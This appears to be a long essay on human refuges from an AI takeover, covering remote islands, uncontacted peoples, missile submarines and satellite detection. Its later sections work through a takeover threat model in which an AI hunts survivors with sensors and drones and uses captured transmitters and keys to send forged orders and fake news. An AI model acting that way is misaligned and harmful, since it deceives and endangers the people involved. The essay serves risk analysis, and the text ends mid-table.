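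The people of Tristan da Cunha have survived hardship and long isolation before. In 1885, fifteen men drowned while rowing out to trade with a passing ship, which left only a handful of grown men on the island. After a terrible winter in 1906, the British government offered to evacuate everyone, but the islanders refused. An old encyclopedia entry, *Tristan da Cunha*, repeats a report that no ship called between 1909 and 1919. That may be an exaggeration, but visits were certainly rare.

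Today's islanders would lose more from isolation than their ancestors did. Diesel generators supply their electricity, and without it the freezers, telephones and hospital equipment would stop working. People could go back to salting and drying their food, but they couldn't replace medicines or engine parts.

Storms are a more immediate danger. A storm on 7 July 2026 destroyed a family's house and the telecommunications office, and wrecked a longboat. *Two Months Since the July 2026 Storm* (Kendall, 2026) reports that repairs were still going on two months later, with £250,000 from the British government, private donations and windows sent by ship. A volcanic eruption in 1961 was worse, forcing all of the roughly 260 residents to leave. Most of them returned two years later. If another eruption forced residents to leave after a takeover, there might be nobody to evacuate them.

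Ships can also bring disease. The cruise ship MV Hondius called at Tristan on 15 April 2026, during a hantavirus outbreak among its passengers, and British health officials later reported a suspected case on the island. A naval patrol ship took part in an 18-day deployment from the Falklands to bring medical support, according to MercoPress' *Falklands, HMS Medway delivered medical support to Tristan da Cunha* (2026). If all shipping stopped, the islanders would lose this help but would also be much less likely to catch an imported disease.

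Pitcairn has a warm climate and good volcanic soil, and its people grow sweet potatoes, bananas, citrus fruit and vegetables. It has plenty of land for its 40 or so residents. In 1856, all 193 people then living there moved to Norfolk Island because they feared Pitcairn could no longer support them. A few families soon went back.

Today the greater danger on Pitcairn is having too few people. Many residents are elderly, and it takes a strong crew to bring a longboat through the surf. The supply ship MV Silver Supporter brings fuel, building materials and groceries from New Zealand a few times a year. It also carries passengers from Mangareva, in French Polynesia, with 20% more sailings added for 2025 and early 2026, according to Visit Pitcairn's *2025/2026 shipping schedule is now!*. If the ship stopped coming, the residents could feed themselves at first, but a few deaths or injuries might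 leave nobody able to launch the boats or repair the roofs.

Larger islands often run short of supplies sooner. The Tribune's *Fuel and food supply woes mount in Crooked Island* (2026) reported that Crooked Island, in the Bahamas, was short of food and fuel after three weeks without its mailboat. When shipping to Taveuni, which Fijians call the Garden Island, stopped in July 2026, a supermarket owner warned that the island could run short of food, according to fijivillage's *Taveuni could run short of food as shipping disruption continues* (2026). People can survive after the shops empty, especially on fertile land, but a community that has stopped growing its staples needs at least a season to start again.

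### Tikopia and North Sentinel

Tikopia is the best example of a tiny island that fed its people for a very long time. It covers less than five square kilometres and had about 1,200 people when the anthropologist Raymond Firth lived there in the late 1920s. Each person had about 0.4 hectares, including the steep slopes and the lake.

The islanders turned almost all the usable land into a kind of orchard. Coconut palms, breadfruit and other useful trees grew above shorter plants, with yams and taro beneath them. Around 1600 they killed all their pigs, which ate and damaged crops. They also fermented breadfruit in pits, where the paste kept for years, and ate it after cyclones stripped the trees.

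This system depended on limiting the population. Families used contraception, abortion and infanticide, and expected some younger sons not to marry. Young men went on ocean voyages from which few returned. These limits would be a poor model for a refuge that needed to grow, although the farming methods would still be useful.

Tikopians weren't completely cut off. They traded and intermarried with people on other islands, including Anuta, more than 100 kilometres away, and imported some of their stone. Cyclones in 1952 and 1953 caused a famine that would probably have killed many more people if the colonial government hadn't sent food. Everyone survived another severe cyclone in December 2002, many by sheltering under overhanging rocks, even though help took about a week to arrive.

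The people of North Sentinel, in India's Andaman Islands, live with far less outside contact. They hunt, gather and fish on about 60 square kilometres of forest and reef, and drive away almost everyone who lands. Indian officials counted 15 of them from a distance in 2011, but most estimates of their population range from 50 to 200. Turchin and Green note that the islanders apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed, and think they might carry on unchanged if the rest of humanity disappeared.

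That seems plausible, because they don't depend on deliveries. They do use some outside goods, such as iron from shipwrecks, which they hammer into arrowheads. But their ancestors managed without iron, and the wrecks would last for many years.

### Islands that ran out of people

Past isolation provides evidence in both directions:

| Island | Land area | Largest population | Length of settlement | Outcome |
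|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tikopia | Under 5 km² | About 1,750 | About 3,000 years | People still live there |
| Rapa Nui | 164 km² | Perhaps 3,000–4,000 before European contact | About 800 years | Population almost died out in the 1870s, then recovered |
| Pitcairn, first settlement | Under 5 km² | Probably under 100 | A few centuries | Empty by 1790 |
| Henderson | About 37 km² | A few dozen | A few centuries | Empty by 1606 |
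| St Kilda | About 7 km² (main island) | About 180 | At least 2,000 years, with possible gaps | Last 36 residents left in 1930 |

Two studies from 2024 make it unlikely that the society on Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, collapsed before the first Europeans arrived in 1722. The island used to be the standard example of an isolated society that destroyed itself. In the popular version, the population reached 15,000 or more, cut down every tree, and collapsed into hunger and war.

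Dylan Davis and colleagues looked for Easter Island's rock gardens, where farmers covered the soil with stones to keep it moist and add minerals. They surveyed some gardens on foot, then trained a computer to recognise others in shortwave infrared satellite images, which show differences between rock, moisture and vegetation. The gardens covered only 0.76 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the lowest previous estimate. With fish and other crops, the island could probably have fed about 3,000 people, roughly the number that early European visitors described. If so, its population could not have collapsed from 15,000.

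Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues tested the same story with DNA from 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population crash would have left the survivors' descendants unusually closely related. The genomes showed no sign of a crash in the 1600s and were consistent with a small founding group that grew steadily until the 1860s.

Slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people from Easter Island in 1862 and 1863, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 people were left on the island.

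The people of Rapa Nui lost their large trees, and by 1722 they had only small, leaky canoes. This supports Turchin and Green's worry about Kerguelen, since people without timber may find it very hard to leave. It also shows that people can live without timber for a long time if they can still farm. Turchin and Green say Rapa Nui supported thousands of people for over 1,000 years, but most archaeologists now date its settlement to around 1200, which leaves about five centuries of isolation before 1722.

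Pitcairn and Henderson are more discouraging examples. Polynesians settled both islands and stayed for several centuries. The archaeologist Marshall Weisler traced the movement of stone tools and shells between them and Mangareva, several hundred kilometres to the west. Pitcairn had good stone for tools, Henderson had turtles and seabirds, and Mangareva had pearl shell, more land and many more people.

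This trade stopped around 1500, possibly because deforestation and fighting on Mangareva left nobody able to make the voyages. Henderson is a block of raised coral with little soil, hardly any fresh water and no stone suitable for good tools. People there made tools from clamshell and coral for a time, but Spanish sailors found the island empty in 1606. Pitcairn was empty too when the Bounty mutineers arrived in 1790. Nobody knows whether the last inhabitants died or sailed away.

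The community on St Kilda, off western Scotland, lasted much longer on seabirds, sheep and a little barley. In the 1720s smallpox killed most of the people on the main island, and the landowner sent new settlers. By the twentieth century the islanders relied on tourists, mail and outside food, and many of the young had emigrated. In 1930 the remaining 36 asked the government to evacuate them, a few months after a young woman died in hospital on the mainland. There were still birds to eat, but too few healthy adults to do the work, and the mainland offered an easier life.

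After a global catastrophe, islanders with no mainland to escape to might hold on longer, but they might also have no neighbours left to help them. Henderson and St Kilda were both settled for centuries, yet they depended on their neighbours more than that suggests. Neighbours could send wives, tools or replacement crews.

### Island nations and imported fuel

Large islands have enough people to survive many local losses, and some can keep out a disease. In November 1918 the ship Talune brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. A quarantine spared American Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away.

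In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, looked for islands that could preserve a technological society through a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. They combined 14 international indices into a score between 0 and 1. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. These scores rank the islands and are not probabilities of survival. Boyd and Wilson also found that islands had done relatively well early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

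In a 2022 study, Boyd and Wilson examined nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. They took each country's food production per person, reduced it by the loss that a climate and crop model predicted, and checked whether at least 2,200 calories a day remained. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 island nations would still have enough food: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

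New Zealand's production fell from 9,569 calories per person per day to about 4,000. That is still 1.8 times the minimum, so the country could feed about four million people as well as its own five million. Australia could feed another 85 million. These figures come from an early version of the study, and Boyd and Wilson later revised some of them without changing their main conclusions.

An AI takeover might not darken the sky, and harvests would then be much better to begin with. But it could easily end trade, and Boyd and Wilson, looking more closely at New Zealand, found that losing trade alone might do enormous damage. Tractors, milk processing, refrigeration and food transport all need fuel or parts from abroad. They think the country could decline to a non-industrial farming society like those of the eighteenth century. Turchin and Green were more hopeful, and thought New Zealand might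 keep mid-twentieth-century technology.

New Zealand's fuel would run down quickly. The country closed its only oil refinery, at Marsden Point, in 2022 and imports all its refined fuel. The government now stores about 90 million litres of diesel there, roughly nine days of normal use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026). Fuel companies must by law keep at least 21 days of diesel in the country, according to Scott3 in *2026 Fuel Prices & Security of Supply* on the Geekzone forum.

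Together, these stocks would last 30 days at normal consumption. If farming and food deliveries took a tenth of that and the government stopped all other use, the stocks would last about 300 days, long enough for one harvest. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the government would have to act at once. When the stocks ran out, farmers would need fuel made from crops, electric vehicles that still worked, or horses, though New Zealand has far too few horses trained to plough.

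Such a decline could kill many people through hunger, disorder and lack of medicine. Yet even a New Zealand reduced to eighteenth-century conditions would be far better for keeping humanity alive than a village on Tristan. It would still have millions of sheep and cattle, forests for timber, coal, and hydroelectric dams that might run for years. But its cities, ports and armed forces would give an adversary more reason to take control of it than of a small island.

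### Uncontacted peoples and consent

Communities that have never had deliveries are the best able to live without them. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries in October 2025, well above the "more than 100" that Beckstead used. About 95 per cent of them live in the Amazon, and only a few live on islands. Many of the groups are small, and some are the last remnants of larger peoples.

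By the same count, loggers threaten nearly two-thirds of the groups, miners about two-fifths, and agricultural companies around a fifth. Missionaries, drug traffickers and people looking for attention online also try to reach some of them. Survival International warned that half the groups could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did nothing. In March 2025 an American landed on North Sentinel and left a can of cola and a coconut on the beach. Nobody attacked him, but he could have done the islanders serious harm by bringing a cold or measles.

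Contact with outsiders has exposed isolated peoples to deadly disease. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized an elderly couple and four children on North Sentinel and took them to Port Blair. The couple soon fell ill and died. He sent the children home with gifts, and they may have carried an infection back with them. In Peru, disease killed roughly half of the Nahua people in the years after loggers made contact with them in the 1980s.

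Describing these peoples as humanity's reserve raises a moral objection. They haven't agreed to the role, and most of them have shown as clearly as they can that they want outsiders to stay away. They have a right to their land and lives because they are people, whether or not their survival is useful to anyone else. Thinking of them as a reserve could also lead to bad decisions. A planner might refuse medicine to a group that asked for it, or stop its members from leaving the forest, to keep them isolated. Another might want to give them seeds, tools or lessons in rebuilding civilisation.

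The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for free, prior and informed consent to projects that affect them, but outsiders can't ask isolated groups for consent without making the contact these groups are avoiding. Any attempt to improve these groups' prospects as a refuge would therefore begin by exposing them to infection and overriding their choice to remain isolated.

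Governments can protect the rights of isolated communities by keeping out loggers, miners and missionaries, enforcing the boundaries of their land, and having medical teams ready in case a group seeks help. The same measures also preserve the isolation and skills that might carry these communities through a catastrophe elsewhere. If a group decides to make contact, its members should be free to do so, even if that leaves one fewer isolated community.

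## Whether a hidden submarine could be found

A missile submarine is harder to find than any of the other refuges, but only while it stays deep, slow and silent. An adversary with today's sensors probably wouldn't find one in the open ocean before the crew ran short of food. The adversary's chances would be much better if it could learn where to look from naval records, or if the submarine had to surface.

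### How passive sonar works

Seawater blocks light and radio within a short distance but carries sound a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar only listens, using underwater microphones called hydrophones that sit on the seabed, hang from buoys or trail behind a ship in a long line.

A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make noise, which weakens as it spreads. A hydrophone picks up this noise mixed with the sounds of waves, rain, ships and animals. A group of hydrophones, called an array, can pick out sound from one direction and cancel much of the rest. A computer then checks whether the remaining sound is strong enough to be treated as a submarine.

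Engineers measure all this in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a tenfold change in the sound's intensity. The sonar equation adds up the steps. An array can detect the boat when

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

SL is the boat's noise one metre away, TL is the sound lost on the way to the array, NL is the background noise, AG is the gain from the array, and DT is the threshold for a detection.

Suppose a quiet boat makes 110 dB of noise, the background is 65 dB, the array gain is 20 dB and the detection threshold is 0 dB. The array can then detect the boat as long as the sound loses no more than 110 − 65 + 20 = 65 dB on the way. If the sound spreads equally in all directions, it loses 20 log₁₀ r dB over r metres, which reaches 65 dB at about 1.8 kilometres.

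Submarines' real noise levels are secret. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese claim that the noise of China's missile submarines had fallen to 120 dB, which is as loud as an older American attack submarine and louder than an Ohio-class submarine. A level of 120 dB would raise the detection range in the example to 5.6 kilometres. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, even though both had good sonar.

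### Why some sounds carry further

Low-frequency sound travels farthest because seawater absorbs roughly 1 dB per kilometre at 10,000 hertz but only about a thousandth of that at 100 hertz. A submarine's rotating machinery produces steady tones, and a computer that analyses only the frequency of one tone can ignore the noise at all the others. Narrowing the band from 100 hertz wide to 1 hertz wide removes about 20 dB of background noise. Submarine builders therefore mount machinery on flexible supports to keep its vibrations away from the hull.

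The ocean can also trap sound. Sound travels more slowly in colder water and faster under higher pressure, so in much of the deep ocean its speed is lowest about a kilometre down. Sound bends towards that depth and can travel along it for hundreds or thousands of kilometres without hitting the surface or the seabed. Because sound in this channel spreads mostly sideways, it weakens by 10 dB with each tenfold increase in distance, instead of 20 dB.

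The table compares sound that spreads in all directions with sound in a channel, which spreads in all directions for the first kilometre and only horizontally after that. This simple channel model makes a submarine easier to hear than it really would be, because only part of its noise enters the channel.

| Loss the sound can suffer | Range with open spreading | Range in a sound channel |
|---|---|---|
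| 65 dB, the quiet boat above | 1.8 km | 3.2 km |
| 75 dB | 5.6 km | 32 km |
| 85 dB | 18 km | 316 km |

The signal-to-noise ratio at a listening array rises by 10 dB if a submarine emits ten times as much sound power, or if the power of the sea's background noise falls to a tenth. This explains how seabed arrays could follow noisy Soviet submarines across an ocean basin and still miss a modern Ohio-class submarine nearby.

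Speed also greatly affects how far away a submarine can be heard. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study of the ranges at which American sonar could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. A towed array could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a large seabed array could detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres. For a fast submarine, these ranges rose to as much as 49 and 90 kilometres respectively. A crew hurrying towards land because they were short of food would therefore be much easier to hear.

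A takeover might make submarines easier to find. Ships produce much of the ocean's low-frequency noise, so if most of them stopped, the background noise would fall. A drop of 10 dB would triple the detection range in the example.

### Other ways to find a submarine

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a boat that makes no noise. But the sound has to travel both ways, and rubbery tiles on the hull absorb some of it. Stefanick gives ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for one type of active sonar in the shallow Yellow Sea. The submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect its echo, which gives them time to leave. The warning is less useful if silent receivers are scattered around the source, because the crew can't tell where the receivers are.

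A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. A magnetic sensor can detect this distortion from about one kilometre away, according to Stefanick. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some developers of quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms, claim a range of 6 kilometres. That would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive as one with a range of one kilometre, and it would also pick up much more natural magnetic noise.

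A moving submarine stirs the water, and the disturbance can reach the surface as faint waves or currents that satellite radar might detect. Detection is easiest when the boat is fast and shallow and the sea is calm. Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably detect a slow, deep boat, even though American and Soviet researchers had worked on the problem since the 1970s.

Blue-green laser light penetrates seawater better than other colours, but not very far. *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, from the American think tank CSIS, puts the present limit at 200 metres and says some people expect it to reach 500. If each metre of water removed 3 per cent of the light, about one part in 200,000 would survive the trip to a boat 200 metres down and back. At 300 metres, it would be one part in 86 million. Clouds also block the laser.

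Searching the ocean from orbit with a laser would be slow. Stefanick describes a satellite laser that fires about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide hull three times in one pass. If the beam covered a strip 10 metres wide, the satellite would scan about 6,000 square kilometres a day and take more than 160 years to cover the ocean once. A scanning beam could cover more area but would need more power.

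Searching for a submarine's heat is even less promising. If a boat moving at 5 knots released 20 megawatts of waste heat into a wake as wide as its hull, the water would warm by only about 0.014°C. The warm water would usually stop rising before it reached the surface, and infrared satellites measure the temperature of only the top fraction of a millimetre.

### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

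For about a decade, researchers have argued over whether better sensors and computers will make submarines easy to find. Their main concern is nuclear deterrence.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding countries' ability to hide nuclear weapons. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, pointed out that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This is good evidence that a navy's submarines can be tracked without its knowledge, but the Soviet boats were noisy. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were at risk.

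The boldest forecast comes from the Australian National University, where Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Transparent Oceans?* that the oceans were likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They imagined a dense network of sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, underwater drones and the seabed to detect magnetic, chemical and biological traces as well as sound. Software would compare the readings with a detailed model of the ocean and pick out anything unusual.

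The team reached this conclusion by combining expert judgements. Participants in a two-day workshop listed the relevant technologies, such as batteries and underwater communication, and the team gave each possible outcome a starting probability of 50 per cent. The team then estimated how strongly progress in one area would affect another, added opinions based on published papers, and combined everything with a program called Intelfuze.

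The result depends heavily on those estimates. Bradbury and colleagues judged that if a country built the sensor network, there was a 90 per cent chance that the oceans would become transparent. They gave better knowledge of ocean geography the same chance of making the oceans transparent, but gave better hiding technology only a 75 per cent chance of preventing transparency. These inputs are judged probabilities, not detection ranges. In work for the same university project a year earlier, the naval historian Norman Friedman had predicted the opposite, that missile submarines would become harder to find.

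Recent academic assessments are more sceptical that a hidden submarine could be found. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, calls American missile submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable" and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, finds that AI processing of passive sonar is the only technology in the debate that can improve detection, and that its gains are gradual rather than revolutionary.

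Even a more intelligent AI would face limits in finding submarines. If a submarine's sound is too weak when it reaches the hydrophone, the recording may not contain enough information to reveal it. Stefanick adds that too many false alarms can make tracking software fail even with unlimited computing power. AI could also help a navy hide its submarines by producing convincing decoy sounds.

Others expect faster change. Asia Times reports that the researcher David Stupples predicts AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a new system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the British defence institute RUSI, object that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

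China is trying to build such layers. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network meant to reach from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission about the same programme and China's underwater drones, but warned that his conclusions were "necessarily tentative" because so little is public.

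The claims about quantum sensors also conflict. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* predicts that the first country to use them militarily will end the submarine's advantage. The MIT thesis *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* is more cautious, because a sensor still has to distinguish a submarine from natural changes in the magnetic field. China now claims to have a quantum sensor that a drone can carry and a way to track the magnetic traces of wakes, but 19FortyFive's *China's Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* calls both unproven.

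The sceptics have the better evidence about present sensors, because they start from measured ranges and known physics. But part of their case depends on navies fighting back, and after an AI takeover there might be nobody left to do that. Stefanick expects navies to notice a huge new sensor network and defeat it with jamming, decoys and attacks.

### Searching 361 million square kilometres

A fixed sensor with a range of 10 kilometres covers a circle of 314 square kilometres. The world's oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres, so watching all of them would take

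361,000,000 ÷ 314 = about 1.15 million sensors.

Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, which raises the number to about 1.4 million. By comparison, Argo, the international programme that measures temperature and salinity throughout the oceans, has around 4,000 floats. The answer changes greatly with the range:

| Range of each sensor | Sensors without overlap | Sensors with no gaps |
|---|---|---|
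| 1.8 km | 35 million | 43 million |
| 10 km | 1.15 million | 1.4 million |
| 50 km | 46,000 | 56,000 |

Seabed sensors with the shortest range would be useless in most of the ocean. If the water is 4 kilometres deep, a hydrophone on the bottom with a range of 1.8 kilometres can't detect a submarine directly above it. The sensors would have to float at the right depth, and currents would carry them away.

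False alarms would be another problem. If 1.15 million sensors each checked for a submarine once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, they would still produce about 1,650 false alarms a day. Something would have to investigate them, at least until the software could filter them out.

A line of sensors is much cheaper. Thirteen sensors with a range of 10 kilometres could span the 250-kilometre-wide Miyako Strait. They would detect a boat passing through, but not one that had already reached the open Pacific.

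Moving vehicles can search with far fewer sensors, but the submarine moves too and may slip into water they have already checked. If n vehicles search an area A at speed v, and each covers a strip of width W, their chance of finding a given boat by time t is roughly

P = 1 − e^(−nvWt/A).

Stefanick applies this kind of calculation to ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumes that the hunters travel at 10 kilometres an hour, can detect a target 10 kilometres away, know which part of the area each target is in, and face no false alarms or resistance. They would find all five in 63 days if the targets stayed still. If the targets moved, about 180 days of searching would give a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular one and a 77 per cent chance of finding all five.

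### What each level of adversary could do

An adversary would have to rely on sensors that navies have already installed. Most of them monitor straits, coasts and naval bases, so a quiet submarine in the middle of the Pacific would probably go undetected. Warmer water alters the paths that sound takes, which may change how well the sensors work in ways a crew could not easily predict. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) explores this effect.

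Russian and Chinese crews would be in more danger than American ones. Their navies keep missile submarines in protected seas near home, called bastions, which Stefanick estimates at about 3 million square kilometres for each country. Both are adding seabed sensors there to detect American intruders. An AI that took over those sensors could use them to find the submarines they were meant to protect.

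A hunting adversary could send other submarines. The table gives the chance that 100 hunters would find a particular boat within 90 days, with Stefanick's search speed and no false alarms:

| Area to search | Range of 10 km | Range of 1.8 km |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ocean, 361 million km² | 11% | 2% |
| 30 million km² | 76% | 23% |
| 3 million km² | Over 99% | 93% |

These numbers overstate the hunters' chances. Turchin and Green counted 130 to 150 active nuclear submarines of all kinds, so 100 hunters would be nearly every one that doesn't carry ballistic missiles. Many would be in port for repairs, and the rest would need crews willing to work for the AI. With a more realistic 20 hunters, a range of 10 kilometres and the whole ocean to search, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The search area affects the chance more than anything else in the table, so a leaked patrol area would be especially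 dangerous.

An adversary that had prepared in advance might avoid having to search by following a submarine from port. Stefanick thinks underwater drones would be poor at this. They run out of energy and have to hand over the pursuit to one another, and if their quiet signals carried only 10 kilometres, it would take about 100,000 drones to cover 10 million square kilometres. But an AI that no navy could threaten any longer could use louder signals. If they carried 50 kilometres, covering the same area would take only 4,000 drones, though each would still have to keep up with the submarine.

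An adversary that can build new equipment could overcome most of these limits. The newsletter writer pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the technologies needed for a disarming nuclear strike, including satellite surveillance, already exist but cost too much. AI that automated research and design could make them affordable, though slow physical experiments would limit how much it sped up the work. Stefanick expected drones that can hunt alone for long periods to develop slowly, but an AI able to take over the world could probably write the software for them.

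Aircraft might find a submarine sooner than a million seabed sensors could. Suppose 1,000 drones were always in the air, flying 100 metres above the sea at 300 kilometres an hour, with magnetic sensors that had a range of one kilometre. Each drone could detect a boat 400 metres down within a strip about 1.7 kilometres wide, and together they could sweep an area equal to the whole ocean in 29 days. They would need about 87 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a moving boat. The AI would need several thousand drones to keep 1,000 in the air, and wrecks and magnetic rocks would cause many false alarms, but this would still be a much smaller project than covering the seabed with sensors.

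The crew's main protection from an AI building a sensor network to find them is the time it would take. At 1,000 sensors a day, making and installing a network of 1.15 million would take more than three years. The crew would run out of food long before the network was finished, unless the AI had begun building it before the takeover.

### Patrol records ashore

Only a few people ashore know a missile submarine's patrol area. An adversary with access to a navy's most secret networks might find the orders for a boat's current patrol. The orders wouldn't give the boat's exact position, because captains normally choose their own route within the assigned area, but they could narrow the search from the whole ocean to a small part of it.

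Knowing when a submarine left port would help searchers only at first. At 5 knots it covers about 220 kilometres a day, so after ten days it could be anywhere within roughly 15 million square kilometres of open ocean. After a month it could be almost anywhere in the ocean it had entered.

A crew who suspected that the adversary had the records could leave their patrol area. If the area covered 3 million square kilometres and they started in the middle, they could be outside it in less than five days at 5 knots. But they would have to know that something was wrong, and their main source of news would be a radio service that the adversary might control.

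### False orders and silence

Radio waves fade quickly in seawater. A signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength over roughly 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, a common frequency for naval broadcasts, that is 1.8 metres, so a submarine must come fairly close to the surface or trail a long wire antenna near it to receive them. At 80 hertz the distance is 28 metres, so signals can reach a deep boat, but they carry only a few characters in several minutes and need enormous transmitters. The United States closed its two transmitters of this kind in 2004.

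A crew on patrol listens to these broadcasts without replying, because a transmission could reveal where the submarine is. Turchin and Green point out that this isolation keeps a submerged boat out of reach of computer viruses and cyberattacks for much of the time. It also means that the crew can't easily question a strange message.

Navies encrypt their messages, and an order to launch nuclear weapons must also match codes kept on board, so an outsider would find either very hard to fake. But an AI that had taken control of the transmitters, the encryption keys and the officers who used them could send orders that looked genuine. A routine instruction to return early, or to meet a supply ship at a certain place, would bring the boat to the surface without any search, so the AI would not need to fake a launch order.

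The adversary could also cut off the broadcasts. The crew would know that something had happened, but not whether it was a broken transmitter, a nuclear war or a takeover. They could raise an antenna to search for civilian stations or amateur radio operators, or look through the periscope for lights on a coast, but either would bring them nearer the surface. An AI could also fill the airwaves with invented news, and the crew would have few independent facts to check it against.

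### Letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. Each submarine keeps its letter in a safe. If the crew loses contact with the government, the captain may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

The letter tells the captain what to do with the boat's nuclear weapons. According to most accounts, a prime minister can order the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement, or to place the boat under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. One of the checks before opening the letter is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

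This procedure suits a sudden nuclear attack, which would silence many stations at once, but it suits an AI takeover much less well. If the AI kept the radio programmes and naval messages going, the captain would have no reason to open the safe. If it stopped them, the captain might wrongly conclude that another country had attacked.

The letter's instructions could also put the crew in danger. An order to join an ally might send them to a port that the AI already controlled. Firing a missile would show satellites where the boat was, and might kill millions of people in a country that had done nothing. A prime minister who took the risk of a takeover seriously could instead tell the captain in the letter to stay hidden, distrust later orders and look for a safe place to land.

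### Coming to the surface

All these ways of hiding stop working when food runs low and the crew have to go ashore. Stefanick says navies must assume that satellites can detect a submarine on the surface. Satellites already pass over most of the ocean every few hours, and those with radar work at night and through cloud. An adversary who was watching would probably notice a 170-metre submarine anchored off a small island for several days.

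The crew could reduce the risk by surfacing only briefly, between satellite passes, to send people and supplies ashore by raft. They would need an accurate list of satellite orbits, and the list they brought from port would become less reliable as orbits changed and the adversary launched new satellites. Moving 155 people and their stores this way could take many nights.

Once everyone was ashore, the submarine would be the most conspicuous thing on the coast. A few people could take it back out to sea, but they would need some of the remaining food. The crew could also sink it in deep water, which would remove the evidence, but they would lose its electricity, its shelter and any way to leave.

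## Whether stations, islands and mines could be found

The positions of most of these places are already public. The Antarctic Treaty requires each member country to tell the others which stations its people occupy. COMNAP, the council of national Antarctic programmes, publishes a list with each station's coordinates and the number of people it can house. Mining companies describe their sites to investors and regulators, and in 2022 Victor Maus and colleagues released a map of about 45,000 mining areas they outlined on satellite images. Tristan da Cunha, Pitcairn and Kerguelen have been on nautical charts for more than 200 years.

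Stations, islands and mines therefore lack a submarine's main protection, but an adversary would still need to learn whether anyone was alive at a site, and where the people had gone if they had left.

### What satellites can detect

The sharpest commercial satellite photographs show details 30 centimetres across. At that resolution, a small house covers several hundred pixels and a person only one or two. Vantor (2026), an American satellite company, can photograph about 3.5 million square kilometres a day at this resolution. It plans to add satellites from 2027 that would let it photograph the same place every 15 minutes.

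Satellites cover some places much better than others. European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) explains that four of the company's six newest satellites stay between 45° north and 45° south. Tristan, Pitcairn and North Sentinel are inside that band. Kerguelen is just outside it, and the Canadian diamond mines and all the Antarctic stations are far outside. Cameras that need sunlight are also useless in the polar night.

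Radar works in the dark and through cloud, because the satellite sends out microwaves and records the echo. The Finnish company ICEYE (2026) sells radar images even sharper than Vantor's photographs, but according to ESA, the European Space Agency, the most detailed ones cover only about 5 by 5 kilometres, so they are better for checking a known site than for searching a continent. NISAR, an American and Indian satellite, is better for wide searches because it maps nearly all the world's land and ice. NASA JPL's *US-India Satellite Delivers Data, Reveals ‘Hummingbird’ in Antarctica* (2026) says that NISAR's longer radar waves can pass through tree canopies.

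NISAR's coverage stops a few degrees short of the South Pole. ICEYE's satellites get no closer to the Pole than about 850 kilometres, and their radar reaches only a few hundred kilometres to the side. Neither system therefore covers the American station at the Pole, but this does little to hide the station because its location, at 90° south, is already known.

Heat cameras show which buildings and machines are warm. SatNews (2026) reported that the British company SatVu had put into commercial service its HotSat-2 satellite, which takes images day and night and records video clips of up to a minute. Another group of satellites is designed only to detect fires. Muon Space launched the first three working satellites in this group in July and plans hourly coverage of the whole world by 2029 (Muon Space, 2026).

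Night lights are the oldest sign of human activity seen from orbit. *Spatiotemporal Characterization of VIIRS Night Light* (2021) describes an American sensor that scans a strip 3,000 kilometres wide at about one in the morning. Each pixel covers a very large area, but Radio Canada International's *NASA satellite imagery reveals the Arctic at night* reports that the sensor can detect a light as small as a street lamp.

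Satellites can also locate radio transmitters. The American company HawkEye 360 flies its satellites in groups of three, which receive the same signal at slightly different moments. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so these timing differences show roughly where the signal came from.

| Method | Finest detail | How often over one place | Main limits |
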